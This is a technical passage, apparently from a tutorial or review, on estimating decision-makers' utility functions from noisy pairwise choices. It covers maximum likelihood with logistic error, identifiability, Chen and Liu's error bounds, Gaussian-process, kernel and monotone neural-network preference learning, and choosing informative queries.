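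The frequencies in the table are close to their expected values, but real frequencies would vary by chance. With 300 answers, the usual large-sample approximation gives 95% margins of error of about ±0.11 for u(50) and ±0.07 for both u(75) and σ. With 25 answers to each query instead of 100, the margins would be twice as wide.

Imposing concavity again forces the estimate onto the straight line, with u(50) = 0.5 and u(75) = 0.75. The estimated σ is about 0.196, so the decision-maker looks about as noisy as before.

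| Restriction | u(50) | u(75) | σ | Sure choices predicted per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or increasing only | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 27, 82, 38 |
| Increasing and concave | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 50, 78, 32 |

The analyst can detect the mistake by fitting both versions. The observed answers are about 200,000 times less probable under the best concave utility than under the unrestricted one, mainly because the concave utility predicts an even split on the first query. An analyst who fits only the concave version would see a plausible σ and a straight line, and would notice the problem only by comparing the predicted frequencies with the observed ones.

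### When the answers don't determine an estimate

Maximum likelihood cannot estimate the noise scale σ if the decision-maker's answers are all consistent with one another. Suppose the analyst asks each of the three queries once, and the decision-maker chooses the lottery, the sure 75 and the lottery, in that order. Any utility function with u(50) below 0.5 and u(75) between 0.5 and 0.9 fits all three answers. Statisticians call such data *separable*. For any of these functions, a smaller σ makes the answers more probable, so the estimate of σ falls to whatever minimum the analyst has set.

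The utilities also become unreliable. If utility only has to be increasing, the formal maximum here is at u(50) = 0 and u(75) = 0.7, because these values put the chosen options as far ahead of the rejected ones as possible. But choosing a 50% chance of 100 over a sure 50 is no evidence that 50 is worthless to the decision-maker. The likelihood is nearly flat near this maximum, so the computer could just as easily return some other value.

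Separation is very common in short questionnaires. If the decision-maker in the example answers each of the three queries once, there is roughly a 90% chance that some increasing utility function fits all the answers without error. Separation can also occur in longer tasks. Carbone and Hey (1995), in *A Comparison of the Estimates of Expected Utility and Non-Expected-Utility Preference Functionals*, asked 40 people to rank 44 lotteries by preference. Two of them clearly ranked the lotteries by expected value, and their expected-utility estimates did not converge because infinitely many sets of utilities fitted each ranking perfectly.

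The opposite failure is an estimate of γ = 0, or infinite σ, where the best available explanation is that every answer was a coin flip. Chen and Liu give an exact condition for this. The estimate of γ is zero if, for every admissible utility function, the total expected utility of the options the decision-maker chose is no greater than that of the options they rejected.

The running example produces this failure if the analyst asks only the first query and imposes concavity. The decision-maker takes the lottery 73 times and the sure 50 only 27 times, so the total is 46 × (0.5 − u(50)), which no concave utility function can make positive. The analyst would therefore conclude from a fairly consistent preference for the lottery that the decision-maker answers at random. An infinite σ can be a sign of either a careless respondent or a wrong shape restriction, and Chen and Liu suggest relaxing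 the restrictions when it occurs.

### Which queries determine the utilities

Even when the answers are neither separable nor hopeless, they may not determine a single utility function. Suppose the analyst drops the third query and asks only about a sure 50 and a sure 75 against a 50% chance of 100. The following three decision-makers would give the same answers equally often:

| σ | u(50) | u(75) | Chance of choosing a sure 75 over a 90% chance of 100 |
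|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 48% |

No number of repetitions can distinguish between them, but the missing third query can, as the last column shows. Some queries that look new would not help. For example, a 50% chance of 75 against a 25% chance of 100 is the second query with both chances halved. Its expected-utility difference is half as large, so under the logistic model it provides no information about the utilities beyond what the second query provides.

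Chen and Liu express this with a matrix. Each query becomes a row containing its probability differences p_kj for every breakpoint except the lowest payoff, whose utility is fixed at zero. With P as the matrix of all K rows, the *information matrix* is

Σ_D = PᵀP / K

If this matrix has full rank, N − 1, and the estimate of γ is positive, then only one set of utilities and one σ maximize the likelihood. Full rank means that the matrix includes N − 1 rows, none of which is a linear combination of the others. The rows in the running example, (1, 0, −0.5), (0, 1, −0.5) and (0, 1, −0.9), meet this condition. They would not if the halved query, (0, 0.5, −0.25), replaced the last row, because it is half the second row.

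The condition rules out a natural kind of questionnaire, in which every query introduces a payoff that hasn't appeared before. Each answer then brings at least one new unknown, so the answers never outnumber the unknowns. Reusing the same payoffs with different probabilities avoids this.

Full rank is a minimum requirement. The smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix measures how much information the queries provide about the combination of scaled utilities they determine least well. In the example it is about 0.015, and in that combination all the scaled utilities rise or fall nearly in proportion. That is mostly a change in σ, so the three queries determine the shape of the utility function better than the amount of noise. The matrix doesn't depend on the answers, so an analyst can calculate it before asking anything and use it to choose better queries.

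### How quickly the error shrinks

When the information matrix has full rank, Chen and Liu prove a limit on the error in the scaled utilities at the breakpoints. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(2 / (ω√λ)) · √((N − 1 + 2√((N − 1)·log(1/δ)) + 2·log(1/δ)) / K)

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix and ω is 1/(2 + 2·exp(2c)), where c is the upper limit on 1/σ. The error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true lists of scaled utilities, which is at least as large as the error at any single breakpoint. For a fixed set of breakpoints, the bound halves when the number of queries quadruples.

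There is a further error between the breakpoints, where the estimate is only a straight line. It is at most L·c times the widest gap between neighbouring breakpoints, so it shrinks like 1/N if the breakpoints are evenly spread. Chen and Liu therefore give the total error as being of order

1/N + √(N/K)

Adding breakpoints makes the first term smaller but the second larger, because the same answers have to determine more utilities. The analyst has to increase both the number of breakpoints, N, and the number of queries, K, with K growing faster. If the information matrix does not have full rank, the bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink however many queries the decision-maker answers.

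The bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee. Chen and Liu set c to 100 in their simulations, which makes 1/ω about 10⁸⁷. Even with c = 5, the true value of 1/σ in the running example, the bound after 300 answers is above 100,000, while the scaled utilities lie between 0 and 5.

The stated rate is also too optimistic, because it treats λ as a constant. The squared probability differences in a single query add up to at most 2, so the N − 1 eigenvalues of the information matrix do too. The smallest is therefore at most 2/(N − 1), a ceiling that falls as the analyst adds breakpoints. Putting this ceiling into the bound changes √(N/K) to order N/√K, so the bound goes to zero only if K grows faster than N². Doubling the number of breakpoints would then require about four times as many queries to keep this part of the bound the same, whereas Chen and Liu's rate implies twice as many. The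 actual error may well be smaller than the bound.

Chen and Liu assume concavity, but their proofs don't use it. The proofs use monotonicity to keep every scaled utility between 0 and c, and the slope limit to control the error between breakpoints. The same bounds should therefore hold for an increasing utility of any shape with a known slope limit, such as the one in the running example, although Chen and Liu don't state them for that case. With no shape restriction at all, the scaled utilities could be arbitrarily large or small, so the analyst would have to impose limits on them for the argument to work.

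### Choosing a portfolio with the estimated utility

Chen and Liu use the estimated utility function to choose the portfolio with the highest expected utility of final wealth. They argue that this portfolio is robust to both response error and estimation error. For response error, they add a random error to each portfolio's expected utility and define the portfolio's Preference-at-Risk as the highest level that this sum exceeds with a chosen probability. The error has the same distribution for every portfolio, so Preference-at-Risk differs from expected utility by the same constant for all of them, and the same portfolio maximizes both.

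To account for estimation error, they take the worst case over all the concave utility functions that fit the answers equally well. These functions agree at the breakpoints, and the piecewise-linear one is the lowest everywhere else, so it is always the worst case and the best portfolio is again the same. This protects the investor from not knowing the utility between breakpoints, but not from wrong estimates at the breakpoints, since every function in the set has the same values there. The result depends on concavity, because without it a utility function can dip below the piecewise-linear one.

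### What the simulations show

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated decision-maker with payoffs between $0 and $100,000. The true utility was an exponential curve for a very risk-averse person, for whom a sure $11,500 is about as good as a 50% chance of $100,000. The lotteries had up to three randomly chosen prizes with random probabilities. One query, for example, was a choice between a 35% chance of $32,800 and a 40% chance of $7,800. Chen and Liu averaged all results over 30 runs and measured error in the scaled utility as either the Euclidean distance across all breakpoints or the largest error at any breakpoint.

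They set the true noise scale to 10, which is very large for a utility that runs from 0 to 1. Even in a choice between nothing and $100,000 for certain, the simulated decision-maker takes the money only 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)) = 52.5% of the time. Most pairs of random lotteries are much closer in utility than that, so nearly all the answers are almost coin flips. If the analyst repeated a query, the two answers would differ about 50% of the time, whereas Carbone and Hey's participants gave different answers to only 12% of repeated pairs.

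The first experiment used 50 breakpoints and between 50 and 5,000 queries. When the method estimated σ from the answers, the errors fell towards zero. When Chen and Liu fixed σ at a wrong value of 1 or 100, the errors depended heavily on that value and hardly changed with more data. They sensibly conclude that analysts should estimate σ, but the result follows from how they measured the error. The scaled utility of the best payoff is 1/σ, so its true value is 0.1. Fixing σ at 1 or 100 sets it to 1 or 0.01, so the largest error is at least 0.9 or 0.09 respectively, whatever the decision-maker answers. The comparison doesn't show how much a wrong σ distorts u itself, which is what matters for choosing a portfolio.

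The second experiment compared four versions of the method, again using 50 breakpoints, with 400 to 5,000 queries. One used all three shape restrictions, one dropped the slope limit, one also dropped concavity, and the last used no shape information. All four had smaller errors as the number of queries grew, and the errors fell faster for the versions with more shape information. Dropping the slope limit made almost no difference, because Chen and Liu had set it at 10 per dollar, far above the true curve's steepest slope of about 0.00006.

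The convergence of the fourth version is the most relevant result for an analyst who doesn't want to assume a shape. But the true utility was smooth, increasing and concave in every run, so the experiment measures how much correct restrictions improve the estimate without testing how much incorrect ones would harm it.

In the third experiment, Chen and Liu increased the number of breakpoints to 200 and compared query sets whose information matrix had full rank with query sets whose matrix did not. The table gives the largest error at any breakpoint.

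| Queries | Full rank | Not full rank |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.407 | 0.481 |
| 400 | 0.288 | 0.384 |
| 600 | 0.217 | 0.328 |
| 800 | 0.175 | 0.254 |
| 1,000 | 0.154 | 0.236 |

The full-rank sets did better throughout, reaching an error of about 0.254 after 500 queries, while the others needed 800. This supports the advice to check the rank before asking questions. The smallest eigenvalues reported for the full-rank sets, up to 0.44, are well above the ceiling of 2/199 (about 0.01), so Chen and Liu probably left out the division by K.

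In absolute terms, both sets of estimates are poor. The true scaled utilities all lie between 0 and 0.1, so even the smaller error after 1,000 queries, 0.154, exceeds their range. Ignoring the data and setting every scaled utility to zero, which treats each answer as a coin flip, would have given a largest error of 0.1. The Euclidean distance for the full-rank sets after 1,000 queries is 1.62, also worse than the roughly 1.2 for the all-zero estimate.

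Any error above 0.1 must be an overestimate, because an increasing utility that starts at zero can't be underestimated by more than 0.1 on this scale. In such runs the method fits noise as if it were preference and makes the decision-maker look more consistent than they are, which is typical when 199 unknowns are fitted to 1,000 nearly random answers. If the error kept shrinking in proportion to 1/√K, it would take about 240,000 queries to reduce it to 0.01, a tenth of the range.

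These figures are a poor guide to how many queries a real person would have to answer, because real people are much less noisy. An answer given with σ = 0.2 carries roughly 2,000 times as much information about u as one given with σ = 10, so 1,000 answers from the simulated decision-maker provide about half as much information as a single answer from the decision-maker in the running example. The simulations confirm that the method converges and that true shape restrictions and full rank help. They don't test the method at a realistic level of noise, on a utility with an unusual shape, or with real people.

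### Earlier estimates from real people

Researchers estimated real people's utilities without a formula long before Chen and Liu. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked participants 100 pairwise questions about lotteries. *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) reanalyses the data and describes the design. The 80 participants answered the same questions again several days later, in a new order and with left and right swapped. They could also say they were indifferent. After each session, the experimenters picked one question at random and played out the preferred lottery for real money.

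All the lotteries used the same four sums of money. Under expected utility, Orme and Hey could therefore set the lowest utility to 0 and the highest to 1, then estimate the two in the middle separately for each person, along with the size of the error, without assuming a parametric family. The running example has the same structure, but with a logistic error instead of a normal one. Chen and Liu extend this approach from a handful of payoffs to any number of breakpoints, with shape restrictions, a convex formulation and error bounds. That describes their contribution better than their claim that it is the first study of maximum likelihood for a non-parametric expected-utility model with response error.

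Orme and Hey mainly asked whether more general theories predict choices better than expected utility. Such theories allow, for example, for people who overweight small probabilities. Using likelihood-ratio tests and a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, they concluded that, for many participants, several of these theories had not been shown to be better than expected utility. This gives some support to Chen and Liu's reliance on expected utility, although another theory may describe some people better.

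Carbone and Hey then used Gumbel errors, which give exactly the logistic model, in their 1995 experiment. The same 40 people who ranked the 44 lotteries also answered 94 pairwise questions, again with four possible outcomes. The expected utility model was successfully estimated from the pairwise answers for all 40, and freely estimated utilities fitted each person's answers significantly better than a straight line. Expected utility was the best of the seven models for 18 people, and a more general theory was better for the other 22.

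For all 37 people whose expected-utility estimates converged in both the pairwise and ranking tasks, the two sets of estimates differed significantly. The test doesn't separate changes in utility from changes in the amount of noise, so it doesn't show that their utilities differed. Still, an analyst can't assume that an estimate from pairwise comparisons will predict how the same person behaves in another kind of task.

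Together, the two experiments show that estimating utilities freely is practical with real people when there are few payoffs. Orme and Hey had up to 200 answers per person for three unknowns, or about 67 per unknown, while Chen and Liu's largest simulation had about five.

Shape restrictions have a separate origin. In 1991 the econometrician Rosa Matzkin showed how to estimate a utility function for options with known attributes by assuming only that it was increasing and concave. Earlier work had assumed a formula. As Chen and Liu describe it, Matzkin's method finds the utilities at the observed attributes by maximum likelihood under these constraints, then interpolates between them. It still requires a parametric distribution for the errors. In Matzkin's setting each option is a sure outcome with a single unknown utility, whereas a lottery involves several. Chen and Liu could extend the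 method to lotteries because expected utility is a weighted sum of these utilities, which keeps the log-likelihood concave. If every option is a sure outcome and the analyst drops the slope limit, their convex program reduces to Matzkin's problem.

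## Fitting the utility with Gaussian processes, kernels and neural networks

Estimating a separate utility at each breakpoint is practical when the outcomes are a handful of sums of money, but not when options have several attributes. Suppose the decision-maker is choosing a flat, and the analyst distinguishes five levels each of rent, floor area and commuting time. There are then 125 possible flats, each with its own unknown utility, and with six such attributes there would be 15,625. A few dozen answers would leave nearly all of these utilities undetermined, because without shape restrictions a comparison of two flats gives no information about the others.

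Gu and colleagues describe the traditional remedy, which is to build the utility by adding or multiplying one function per attribute. Adding reduces the six-attribute problem to 30 numbers but rules out interactions between attributes, so a parking space would have to be worth the same in the city centre as in a distant suburb.

A weaker assumption is that similar options have similar utilities. If the decision-maker likes a flat of 60 square metres with a 20-minute commute, they probably like one of 62 square metres with a 22-minute commute about as much. Each answer then also gives some information about flats similar to the two compared. Gaussian processes, kernel methods and neural networks formalise this assumption in different ways.

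### A probability distribution over utility functions

A Gaussian process describes which utility functions an analyst finds plausible before asking anything. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, and its defining property is that the utilities of any finite list of options have a joint normal distribution. The analyst has to specify the mean utility of each option, usually zero for all of them, and the covariance between the utilities of any two options. The function that gives the covariance is called the *kernel*. For a single attribute x, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

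k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The *length-scale* ℓ sets how far apart two options can be and still have similar utilities. The utilities of two options have a correlation of 0.61 when the options are ℓ apart and 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart. With several attributes, the analyst squares the differences and adds them up, often after dividing each difference by its attribute's own length-scale. Functions drawn from this distribution look like smooth, irregular waves. They don't follow any formula and need not be increasing or concave.

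The same approach works for lotteries, because weighted sums of jointly normal quantities are also normal. An analyst can therefore place the Gaussian process on the utility of money and calculate the covariance between any two lotteries from the kernel and the stated probabilities.

### Learning from comparisons

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to update such a distribution with pairwise answers. They use the Gaussian process as the prior and model the probability of preferring A to B, given their utilities, with the probit model, Φ((f(A) − f(B))/τ), rather than the logistic one. Here f is the utility function and τ sets the amount of noise. Chu and Ghahramani note that other error distributions would also work, but normal errors are convenient because they combine easily with a normal prior.

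By Bayes' theorem, the posterior (the updated distribution) is proportional to the prior times the probabilities of all the answers. The posterior is not exactly normal, so Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Finding the utilities at the peak is a convex problem with a single solution. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) reports that the exact posterior is a skewed version of a Gaussian process, and that efficient methods now exist for sampling from it directly.

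The posterior also covers options that have never appeared in a query. For a new pair R and S, the predicted probability of choosing R is

Φ((m_R − m_S) / √(τ² + v))

Here m_R and m_S are the posterior means of the two utilities, and v is the posterior variance of their difference. If the analyst has asked about similar options before, v is small and the prediction depends mainly on the means. If not, v is large and the prediction moves towards 50%. A maximum likelihood estimate alone does not account for this uncertainty.

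For example, suppose the analyst wants to know which room temperature the decision-maker likes, and assumes a length-scale of 2 degrees and a τ of 0.5. The decision-maker chooses 20 °C over 26 °C. After a single answer, the exact posterior mean at temperature x is

0.80 × (k(x, 20) − k(x, 26)) / √(V + τ²)

where V is the prior variance of the difference between the two utilities, here 1.98.

| Temperature (°C) | 14 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
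|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean utility after | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.07 |

The answer raises the estimate for 21 °C almost as much as for 20 °C, although the analyst never asked about 21 °C. It hardly changes the estimate for 14 °C, which is three length-scales away. The analyst is still very uncertain, since the standard deviation at 20 °C has fallen only from 1 to 0.85.

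The length-scale affects how far the answer changes predictions about other options. The next table gives the predicted chance of three later choices, each of which was 50% before the answer.

| Length-scale | 20 over 26 again | 21 over 25 | 14 over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 85% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 degrees | 85% | 79% | 50% |
| 6 degrees | 77% | 74% | 71% |

With a length-scale of half a degree, the analyst learns almost nothing from one choice between two ordinary room temperatures beyond the answer to that query. If the length-scale is 6 degrees, the model uses the same choice to make a fairly confident prediction about whether the decision-maker would prefer extreme cold or extreme heat.

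Chu and Ghahramani choose the values of the length-scale and the noise that make the observed answers most probable, after averaging over all the functions in the prior. They tested the method on five datasets about molecules, computers, houses and shellfish, with 100 to 1,000 training comparisons in each. It got 12–18% of new comparisons wrong, against 13–20% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and was significantly better on three of the five datasets. The "preferred" item in each pair was the one with the higher measured value, so the tests involved no human preferences and the training answers contained no response errors.

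In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a powered hip exoskeleton for walking by having each user try two settings and say which was better. Six numbers define a setting, so a grid with five levels of each would have 15,625 points. With Chu and Ghahramani's probit model, 20 comparisons were enough to find users' preferred settings with a validation accuracy of 90.7%. The tuned device also lowered the energy cost of walking by about 15% compared with walking without assistance, so part of the benefit may come from having an exoskeleton at all rather than from the tuning. Liu and colleagues fixed the length-scale and the noise level before the first query, which probably helped with so few answers.

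### Penalizing roughness

Kernel methods reach a similar estimate without a prior distribution. The analyst looks for the function f that minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty on roughness:

Σ_k log(1 + exp(−Z_k · (f(A_k) − f(B_k)))) + (λ/2)·‖f‖²

As before, Z_k is 1 or −1 depending on the answer. The first part is the negative log-likelihood of the logistic model with σ set to 1, so f is the scaled utility. The kernel determines the norm ‖f‖, which is small for functions that vary gently over one length-scale and large for functions that jump or oscillate. λ sets how much fit the analyst will give up for smoothness.

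The minimum is easy to find even though f could be almost any function, because the representer theorem guarantees that the best f is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the options in the queries. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) needs only one weight per query. The calculation is nearly the same as finding the peak of Chu and Ghahramani's posterior, but with the logistic loss instead of the probit loss.

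When all the answers are consistent with one another, maximum likelihood lets the scaled utilities grow without limit. The penalty also prevents this if λ is positive, because larger utilities have a larger norm. But the size of the estimated utilities, and therefore the apparent noise, then depends partly on the chosen λ.

Kayal and colleagues also attach an uncertainty width to each estimated choice probability. For a pair (A, B) it is proportional to σ_t, where

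σ_t² = V − cᵀ(C + λκI)⁻¹c

V is the kernel's variance for the utility difference between A and B, the vector c contains the covariances between that difference and the differences in earlier queries, and the matrix C contains the covariances among those earlier differences. The width shrinks when the analyst has already asked about similar pairs, but it doesn't depend on the decision-maker's answers.

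The number κ is the largest value of one over the slope of the logistic curve, taken over all pairs of options. When one option is far better than the other, the curve is nearly flat, so answers give little information about the exact size of the gap and κ is large. It equals 4 if all the options are equally good, about 150 for the decision-maker in the running example, and more than 22,000 if scaled utilities range from −5 to 5.

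Kayal and colleagues prove that the true choice probability lies within β·σ_t of the estimate at any chosen confidence level. The multiplier β grows with √κ and with an assumed upper limit on ‖f‖, and the proof assumes that the analyst knows the right kernel and picks queries without looking at the answers. The guarantee is very cautious. With κ at 150, narrowing the 95% interval for one query to ±0.1 would take more than 250,000 repetitions, whereas a standard bound on the observed frequency needs fewer than 200. The algorithm improves on this by discarding bad options each round. Once only close competitors remain, Kayal and colleagues can replace κ with 6, and about 400 repetitions are enough.

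### What the regret bound guarantees

The aim of the algorithm is to find the best option rather than to map the whole utility function, and Kayal and colleagues measure its performance by *regret*. If x* is the best option and the query at step t offers A_t and B_t, the regret after T queries is

R(T) = Σ_t [P(x* over A_t) + P(x* over B_t) − 1] / 2

A query adds nothing to the regret if both options are as good as the best one, and at most 0.5 if both would always lose to the best one. In the running example, where 100 is best, a query between 75 and 50 adds (0.73 + 0.97 − 1)/2 = 0.35, and one between 100 and 75 adds 0.12. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per query approaches zero, so nearly all queries eventually offer only options that are about as good as the best one.

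Kayal and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

√(Γ(T) · T)

Here Γ(T) is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T queries could reveal about a function with the given kernel. It is small for kernels that allow only very smooth functions. Earlier bounds for the same problem were of order Γ(T)·κ²·√T and (Γ(T)·T)^(3/4). The new bound has no factor of κ and matches the best known rate for an analyst who observes noisy numerical ratings instead of choices. By this measure, the analyst loses little by asking which option is better instead of how good each one is. Kayal and colleagues present this comparison with ratings as informal, because the limit for ratings assumes a different kind of noise.

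The bound also shows how much smoothness can offset the effect of adding attributes. For the Gaussian kernel, Γ(T) grows only like a power of log T. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), where d is the number of attributes and ν sets the smoothness. With ν = 2.5, halving the guaranteed average regret takes about 5 times as many queries for one attribute and about 21 times as many for six. The older bound Γ(T)·κ²·√T is useless with six attributes because it grows faster than T.

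In simulations, the algorithm had lower average regret than the leading earlier method on several artificial functions. It also did better on data from the review site Yelp. For that test, Kayal and colleagues described each of 275 restaurants by 32 numbers derived from the text of its reviews and treated users' star ratings as their utilities. A regret bound is of little help to an analyst who also needs the utility of mediocre options, for instance to evaluate lotteries that might yield them, because an algorithm with low regret soon stops including such options in its comparisons.

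### Neural networks that can only increase

A standard Gaussian process does not assume that utility increases with more of a desirable attribute. With few comparisons to learn from, it can rate a flat above another that is larger, cheaper and closer to work. Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that methods that optimize a learned utility can recommend such dominated options because they do not enforce dominance.

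Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, enforce monotonicity with a neural network. The network computes a utility by passing an option's attributes through layers of weighted sums and fixed nonlinear functions. Wang and colleagues replace each weight with its exponential, which is always positive, so the utility generally rises with every attribute. Joseph Sill proved in 1997 that monotone networks can approximate any bounded, continuous, increasing function with bounded slopes as closely as desired. The method therefore restricts the utility's shape without assuming a parametric family.

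They train the network with the hinge loss rather than the logistic loss. For each answer, the loss is

max(0, 1 − α · Z · (g(A) − g(B)))

where g is the network's utility and α is a positive number that the training also adjusts. The loss is zero once the chosen option is ahead by a large enough margin. The hinge loss doesn't correspond to a model of response error, so the method yields a ranking and rough relative differences but no estimate of σ. To measure uncertainty, Wang and colleagues train eight networks from different random starting points, put their outputs on a common scale and look at how much they disagree.

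They tested the ensemble on six simulated design problems, including car safety and the layout of a car's cab, whose options had two to nine attributes. The simulated decision-maker answered 10 or 20 comparisons at the start and one more after each new design, with normally distributed noise. They measured the gap in utility between the best possible design and the best one found so far. Averaged over 20 runs, the ensemble did better than the Gaussian process on every problem. A linear model did slightly better than the ensemble when the true utility was linear, and worse on the other five problems.

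Removing the monotonicity constraint made the ensemble's results worse, but they were still better than those of the Gaussian process, so the constraint explains only part of the ensemble's advantage. Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods on an increasing function of two attributes whose cross-section had two peaks. The ensemble showed both peaks after 15 comparisons and the Gaussian process only after 30. The experiments were not designed to test utilities that fall as some attribute rises.

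Developers of large language models also train neural networks on comparisons. A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers typically train the network to minimize the logistic loss above, with σ fixed at 1. The comparisons usually come from many people, so the number is a scaled utility for the group.

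### A test against simpler curves

Gu and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with the simpler methods that decision analysts normally use. Their inputs were assessed points on the utility curve, such as "the utility of 50 is 0.3", rather than choices. These points came from an earlier stage of questioning. The study therefore tests how well each method fills in a curve between known points, not how well it handles inconsistent answers.

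In one simulation, the true utility was proportional to the square of the payoff, and each method was given four exact points between the lowest and the highest payoff. The typical error (the root of the mean squared error) was 0.025 for a fitted exponential curve, 0.025 for straight lines between the points and 0.007 for the Gaussian process. With seven points, the errors were 0.024, 0.014 and 0.001. The exponential curve hardly improved because the true utility was not exponential. The Gaussian process was also the most accurate in most of the other simulations, but straight lines were more accurate than it was for some exponential utilities when there were only four points.

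Gu and colleagues also ran simulations with noisy points, in which the Gaussian process had a smaller advantage. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005. An analyst would need about 6,400 well-chosen answers from the decision-maker in the running example to measure a single utility that precisely.

The advantage nearly disappeared on real data. Gu and colleagues used utility points that an earlier study had assessed for 48 people, hid some of the points and predicted them from the rest.

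| Method | Typical error, losses (range of 1) | Typical error, gains (range of 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.030 | 0.0086 |
| Straight lines | 0.031 | 0.0091 |
| Power function | 0.039 | 0.0105 |
| Exponential function | 0.041 | 0.0105 |

Both flexible methods clearly outperformed the two parametric families, which is evidence against assuming a family. But for a single attribute with enough assessed points, a Gaussian process is barely better than linear interpolation.

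The Gaussian process did much better with three attributes, where there is no obvious way to join the points. Twenty-two students rated 20 courses that differed in interest, teaching quality and average grade. The Gaussian process predicted held-out average ratings with a mean squared error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0056 for the better of two fits of a parametric model. This was one small dataset, and Gu and colleagues call for more experiments with several attributes.

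### What flexible methods still assume

These methods all avoid parametric families but still make assumptions. Gu and colleagues show that even joining assessed points with straight lines gives the mean prediction of a Gaussian process, the Wiener process, which describes a random walk in continuous time. An analyst who joins the points this way is therefore using that process's kernel without having chosen it. Other kernels favour smoother functions, a long length-scale favours slow changes, and a large λ favours small differences between options. Many functions can fit the same answers, and a neural network's number of layers, starting weights and length of training all affect which one it returns.

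Most of these methods also assume that a single utility function ranks all the options. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) drops this assumption and models the preference within each pair directly, so preferences can form cycles.

The usual defence of such preferences for some functions over others is that data can override them. In the running example, an exponential family permanently excludes the true utility, whereas a Gaussian process only makes it unlikely at first. According to Kayal and colleagues, the functions that common kernels allow can approximate almost any continuous function. As answers accumulate, the likelihood eventually outweighs the prior, and the estimate approaches the true utility.

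How long this takes depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the analyst knows that u(50) is 0.3 and models the utility of money as a straight line plus a departure, which follows a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel and is typically 0.2 in size. The true u(75) is 0.8. The table shows what the analyst believes before asking anything about 75, and roughly what they believe after 36 answers, if σ is known to be 0.2 and every query is as informative as possible.

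| Length-scale | u(75) before asking | Answers needed to match the weight of the prior | u(75) after 36 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 ± 0.12 | 12 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 220 | 0.64 |

With a length-scale of 25, the prior has the same weight as a dozen answers, and three dozen answers mostly correct it. With a length-scale of 50, which does not look extreme for payoffs between 0 and 100, the prior has the same weight as 220 answers, and after 1,000 answers the estimate would still be only 0.77. The defence is correct in the long run, but a few dozen answers are too few for it to hold, particularly if the questions are spread over several attributes.

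Chu and Ghahramani estimate the length-scale from the answers, which helps when there are many answers. They also tried giving each attribute its own length-scale. With 700 comparisons of houses described by 13 attributes, this cut the error rate from 12.9% to 10.4%. With 100 comparisons of molecules described by 27 attributes, the error rate rose from 14.4% to 16.6%, although results varied enough between runs that the rise could be chance. A single length-scale also fits the person with the bill poorly, because their utility changes quickly near 70 and slowly elsewhere.

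Wang and colleagues found a more severe case in a Bayesian neural network, which starts with a prior distribution for every weight. They tried to recover a simple wavy function of one attribute. After 100 comparisons, the network fitted poorly and the distribution of its last-layer weights was almost identical to the prior. The network fitted well after 2,000 comparisons. They attribute the poor fit to a mismatch between the prior, which treats the weights as independent, and comparisons, which reveal only the weights' relative sizes.

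An analyst can check how much an estimate depends on such choices by fitting the same answers with several plausible length-scales or networks. In the table, the estimates after 36 answers are 0.76 and 0.64. The first implies that the decision-maker prefers a sure 75 to a 70% chance of 100, and the second implies the opposite, so the analyst needs to ask more questions about 75 before recommending either option.

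## Choosing the next question when answers are noisy

When answers are error-free, a good query splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half. A noisy answer rules nothing out, so the analyst needs another way to judge a query before asking it. One way is to use the logistic model to predict how far each possible answer would shift the estimates.

### How much a single answer reveals

Let p be the probability that the decision-maker chooses A over B, and let x be the difference between the chances of one particular payoff under A and under B. If the scaled utility of that payoff rises slightly, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A rises at the rate x(1 − p), and the logarithm of the probability of choosing B falls at the rate xp. Steep rates mean that the answer helps to tell nearby values of the utility apart. Averaging the squared rates over the two answers gives

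p · x²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · x²p² = p(1 − p) · x²

If everything else is known, the variance of the payoff estimate after n answers is roughly 1/(nI), where I is the query's *Fisher information* about the payoff.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 0.25 when the options are equally good, 0.07 when the decision-maker picks the better one 92% of the time, and 0.007 at 99.3%. The factor x² measures how different the lotteries are. In the running example, a sure 50 is exactly as good as a 30% chance of 100, and a 50% chance of 50 is exactly as good as a 15% chance of 100. The second query halves every probability difference, so four answers to it are as informative as one answer to the first. The most informative queries therefore compare very different lotteries that are about equally good.

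### Why exact ties can't reveal the noise

Suppose the analyst has somehow found two exact ties, a sure 50 against a 30% chance of 100 and a sure 75 against an 80% chance of 100. The decision-maker splits evenly on both. With γ = 1/σ, the log-odds give

v(50) − 0.3γ = 0
v(75) − 0.8γ = 0

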